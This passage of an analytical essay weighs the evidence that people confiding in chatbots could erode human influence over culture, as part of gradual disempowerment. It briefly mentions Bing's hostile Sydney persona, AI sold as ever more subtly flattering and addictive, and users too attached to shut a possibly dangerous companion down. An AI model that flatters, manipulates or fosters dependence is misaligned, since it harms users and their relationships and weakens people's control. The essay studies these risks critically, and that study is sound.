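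Sharma and colleagues suggest how these individual effects could contribute to gradual disempowerment. Before people compete with AI systems that work alone, they will compete with people who use AI. If people work faster when they let Claude make value judgements for them, employers may prefer those who do, and more of the work that shapes culture will reflect values that nobody fully chose. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

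### Which steps have evidence behind them

Hardly anyone disputes that ideas have needed human hosts. The claim that this protected people from the worst ideas is weaker, because harmful customs have lasted for centuries in communities that survived. Kulveit and colleagues accept that the protection was imperfect. Surveys of chatbot users can't show whether the claim is true.

Many people already turn to chatbots for support or company, which is good evidence that AI supplies attention and patience that people want. The relief doesn't seem to last, but the argument depends only on people continuing to come back.

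The evidence that AI is taking over human roles is mixed. The French trial and the trial in which people gave up AI both suggest some displacement. But most people who confide in chatbots also have friends or family to confide in, and it is still unknown whether chatbots keep people away from professionals. So far, people have mostly used AI alongside their other confidants. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of gradual disempowerment, Jedlička (2026) also notes that there is no conclusive evidence yet of long-term substitution.

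The idea that culture could spread with little human help rests mostly on extrapolation. Kulveit and colleagues give one early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes produced a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models, some of which can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and people did most of the spreading because they found it entertaining. The evidence from people confiding in chatbots is even weaker. They pick up some of a chatbot's wording and ideas, but nobody has tracked whether these spread into the wider culture.

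No study has measured whether people are less able to steer their culture. The nearest evidence is on trust in government, which has barely changed across OECD countries since 2021. If chatbots were already weakening people's ties to their institutions, one might expect that trust to have fallen. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because people could keep trusting a government they no longer influence.

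If someone is certain of the first two steps and 70% confident of each of the other three, assuming the steps before it hold, they should give the whole argument about culture a probability of about a third (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). That would still be alarming for an outcome this serious, but the 70% is invented, and the available evidence can't rule out a much lower or higher number.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the problem, for example by tracking how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are. Such figures would be useful, but we couldn't tell from them whether Ruth consults a chatbot instead of Tom or in addition to him. It would be more informative to ask people every year whose advice they followed in their last important decision, and who had asked them for advice. If fewer people said they had been asked for advice, that would be an early sign of the loss Knox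 and colleagues describe.

### Is confiding too small a part of life to matter?

In mid-2025, the average ChatGPT user seems to have spent less than a minute a day discussing personal matters with it. People also get their ideas from parents, colleagues, schools and television, so it is natural to doubt that confiding in chatbots could change a culture.

But time is a poor measure of influence. Someone might talk to her colleagues about invoices for 30 hours a week and spend two minutes asking a chatbot whether to leave her husband. In private conversations, people also often decide how to treat each other, which is a large part of what Kulveit and colleagues mean by culture. This shows only that conversations with chatbots could have a large influence for the time they take.

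Confiding might also become more common. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) assumes that people will hand more decisions to AI as it improves, until deciding for themselves would only give worse results. The evidence for a steady rise is mixed. Use of chatbots for mental health advice grew quickly among young Americans in 2025, but social use barely changed in the year-long panel of adults in four countries.

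The wider argument doesn't depend on people confiding in chatbots. Even if everyone stopped telling chatbots their troubles, or chatbots turned out to be very good for friendship, AI could still replace workers and officials, and people could still lose their economic power. Evidence about confiding can strengthen or weaken only one part of the argument, and probably not the most important one.

### Can people simply stop?

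Asking ChatGPT about a quarrel doesn't permanently disempower anyone by the standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which requires that people lose both their influence and every realistic way of regaining it. The paper explains that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules or take the decisions back. Nobody forces Ruth to use ChatGPT, and about a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered a second survey had given up the app within a year.

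However, people who stop confiding in a chatbot may not regain a friendship that has already faded. Kulveit and colleagues add that opting out gets harder as more of social life takes place through AI.

People may also not want to stop. Knox and colleagues describe an "empathic shutdown problem", in which people are so attached to an AI companion that they refuse to shut it down even if they believe it is dangerous. Nothing that serious has happened with a chatbot, but protests by attached users helped bring back GPT-4o.

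Societies might stop even if individuals don't. Davidson (2025) argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a gradual problem, unlike a sudden AI takeover, leaves time to understand it and respond. He also expects culture to correct itself to some extent, because the next generation will see people whom AI exploits do badly and lose status, and will copy those who flourish instead.

This correction works only if the harm is visible. It might work for someone who spends all night with an AI girlfriend and loses his job. It would work much less well for a 0.1 standard deviation increase in loneliness, which nobody could see in a friend, or if Ruth's chatbot use harms Tom. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that culture shapes what people want. People who grew up confiding in AI might see nothing to correct.

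Jedlička objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. They describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest, regulation and political conflict. For example, the Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Some people will grow attached to AI companions, but others will resent anything that seems to limit their freedom, a response psychologists call reactance. Jedlička expects countries to take different paths instead of all moving towards one outcome.

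This is a good objection to any claim that disempowerment is inevitable. It is weaker when applied to confiding in chatbots than to losing jobs, because the Luddites and the screenwriters knew what they stood to lose and whom to blame. Tom has no employer to strike against, and he may not know why Ruth has stopped ringing. Still, some resistance has already started. Twice as many Americans think chatbots hurt lonely people as think they help, and several governments have begun to regulate companion apps. Jedlička also concedes that people could lose influence gradually for a long time before unrest interrupts the process, and that societies may be less lucky with AI than they were with earlier technologies.

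Regulation has its own risk, according to Kulveit and colleagues. A government that decides what chatbots may say about marriage or religion protects people from companies, but it also gains power over their culture. Rules about what counts as good advice would carry more of this risk than rules about reminders and crisis services, which carry little.

### Models learned their culture from people

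A chatbot's advice about quarrels and apologies comes from human writing. One could argue that when Ruth consults ChatGPT, she draws on the experience of millions of people, most of whom she could never have met. In that sense, she may be open to more human influence than before.

That is partly true, and it helps someone whose own circle is narrow or cruel. But the people who wrote those texts are not in a relationship with her. They can't notice that she has started to repeat herself, and they can't change their minds after listening to her. The company also decides, through training, which of the many views in those texts ChatGPT tends to repeat. And as AI systems produce more of the text that later models are trained on, those models learn less directly from people.

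Davidson's stronger version of the objection is that even if AI makes most of what people read and watch, culture will have to please people with money because they will decide what sells. He accepts that this depends on people keeping their economic power. Pleasing people may also not be enough, since what pleases them is often flattery. Davidson himself describes a more pessimistic scenario in which companies sell ever more subtly flattering and addictive AI because customers want it.

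### Advice can also give people more control

ChatGPT might tell Ruth about a free care assessment her mother is entitled to, or help her write a letter that the council finally answers. Either would give her more influence over her life. Sharma and colleagues agree that neither taking advice nor losing a skill is necessarily disempowering. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with a satnav.

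*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) gives a formal way to think about this. It measures everything by the goals a person had at the start:

disempowerment = what she could have achieved without the adviser − what she can expect to achieve with it

Suppose Ruth could have achieved 60 out of 100 without ChatGPT and achieves 70 with it. Her disempowerment is −10, so she has gained. But in the model, under certain assumptions, relying more on the adviser reduces what she can achieve through her own choices. If that score has dropped to 50, she is better off only as long as the advice stays good. If a new version of ChatGPT gives worse advice, she could end up below her original 60.

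The model leaves out the possibility that advice changes Ruth's goals. The argument about culture largely concerns such changes, which are harder to judge. If ChatGPT persuades her that she owes her sister less than she thought, it may have freed her from needless guilt or talked her out of something she valued, and we couldn't tell which from her later satisfaction.

Davidson argues that because humans are often selfish and incompetent, handing decisions to AI could be a good outcome if the AI is aligned, meaning that it serves people's interests. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each AI system could do what its users ask while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. For example, a chatbot could comfort Ruth perfectly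 every evening she asks and still leave Tom without her calls.

Davidson thinks that if AI is aligned, humans are unlikely to all lose power together. He considers it about ten times more likely that a small elite takes most of the power or that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. But if a few executives and officials kept control of the AI systems that everyone else confides in, Ruth would still have lost influence.

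Some people question whether losing influence would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, Matthew Barnett compared humanity's possible decline to the aristocracy's decline after the industrial revolution, which few people now regret. The comparison is less reassuring from the aristocrats' point of view. They also at least lost power to other people, and most of those who now approve of the change are descendants of the people who gained it.

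Researchers could at least test whether people who confide in a chatbot become more or less able to manage without its advice. They could give one group a chatbot that gives verdicts and writes messages for them, and another group a chatbot that asks what they want and helps them write their own. After three months, the researchers would take both chatbots away and compare how people in each group handled their next quarrel and whom they called about it.
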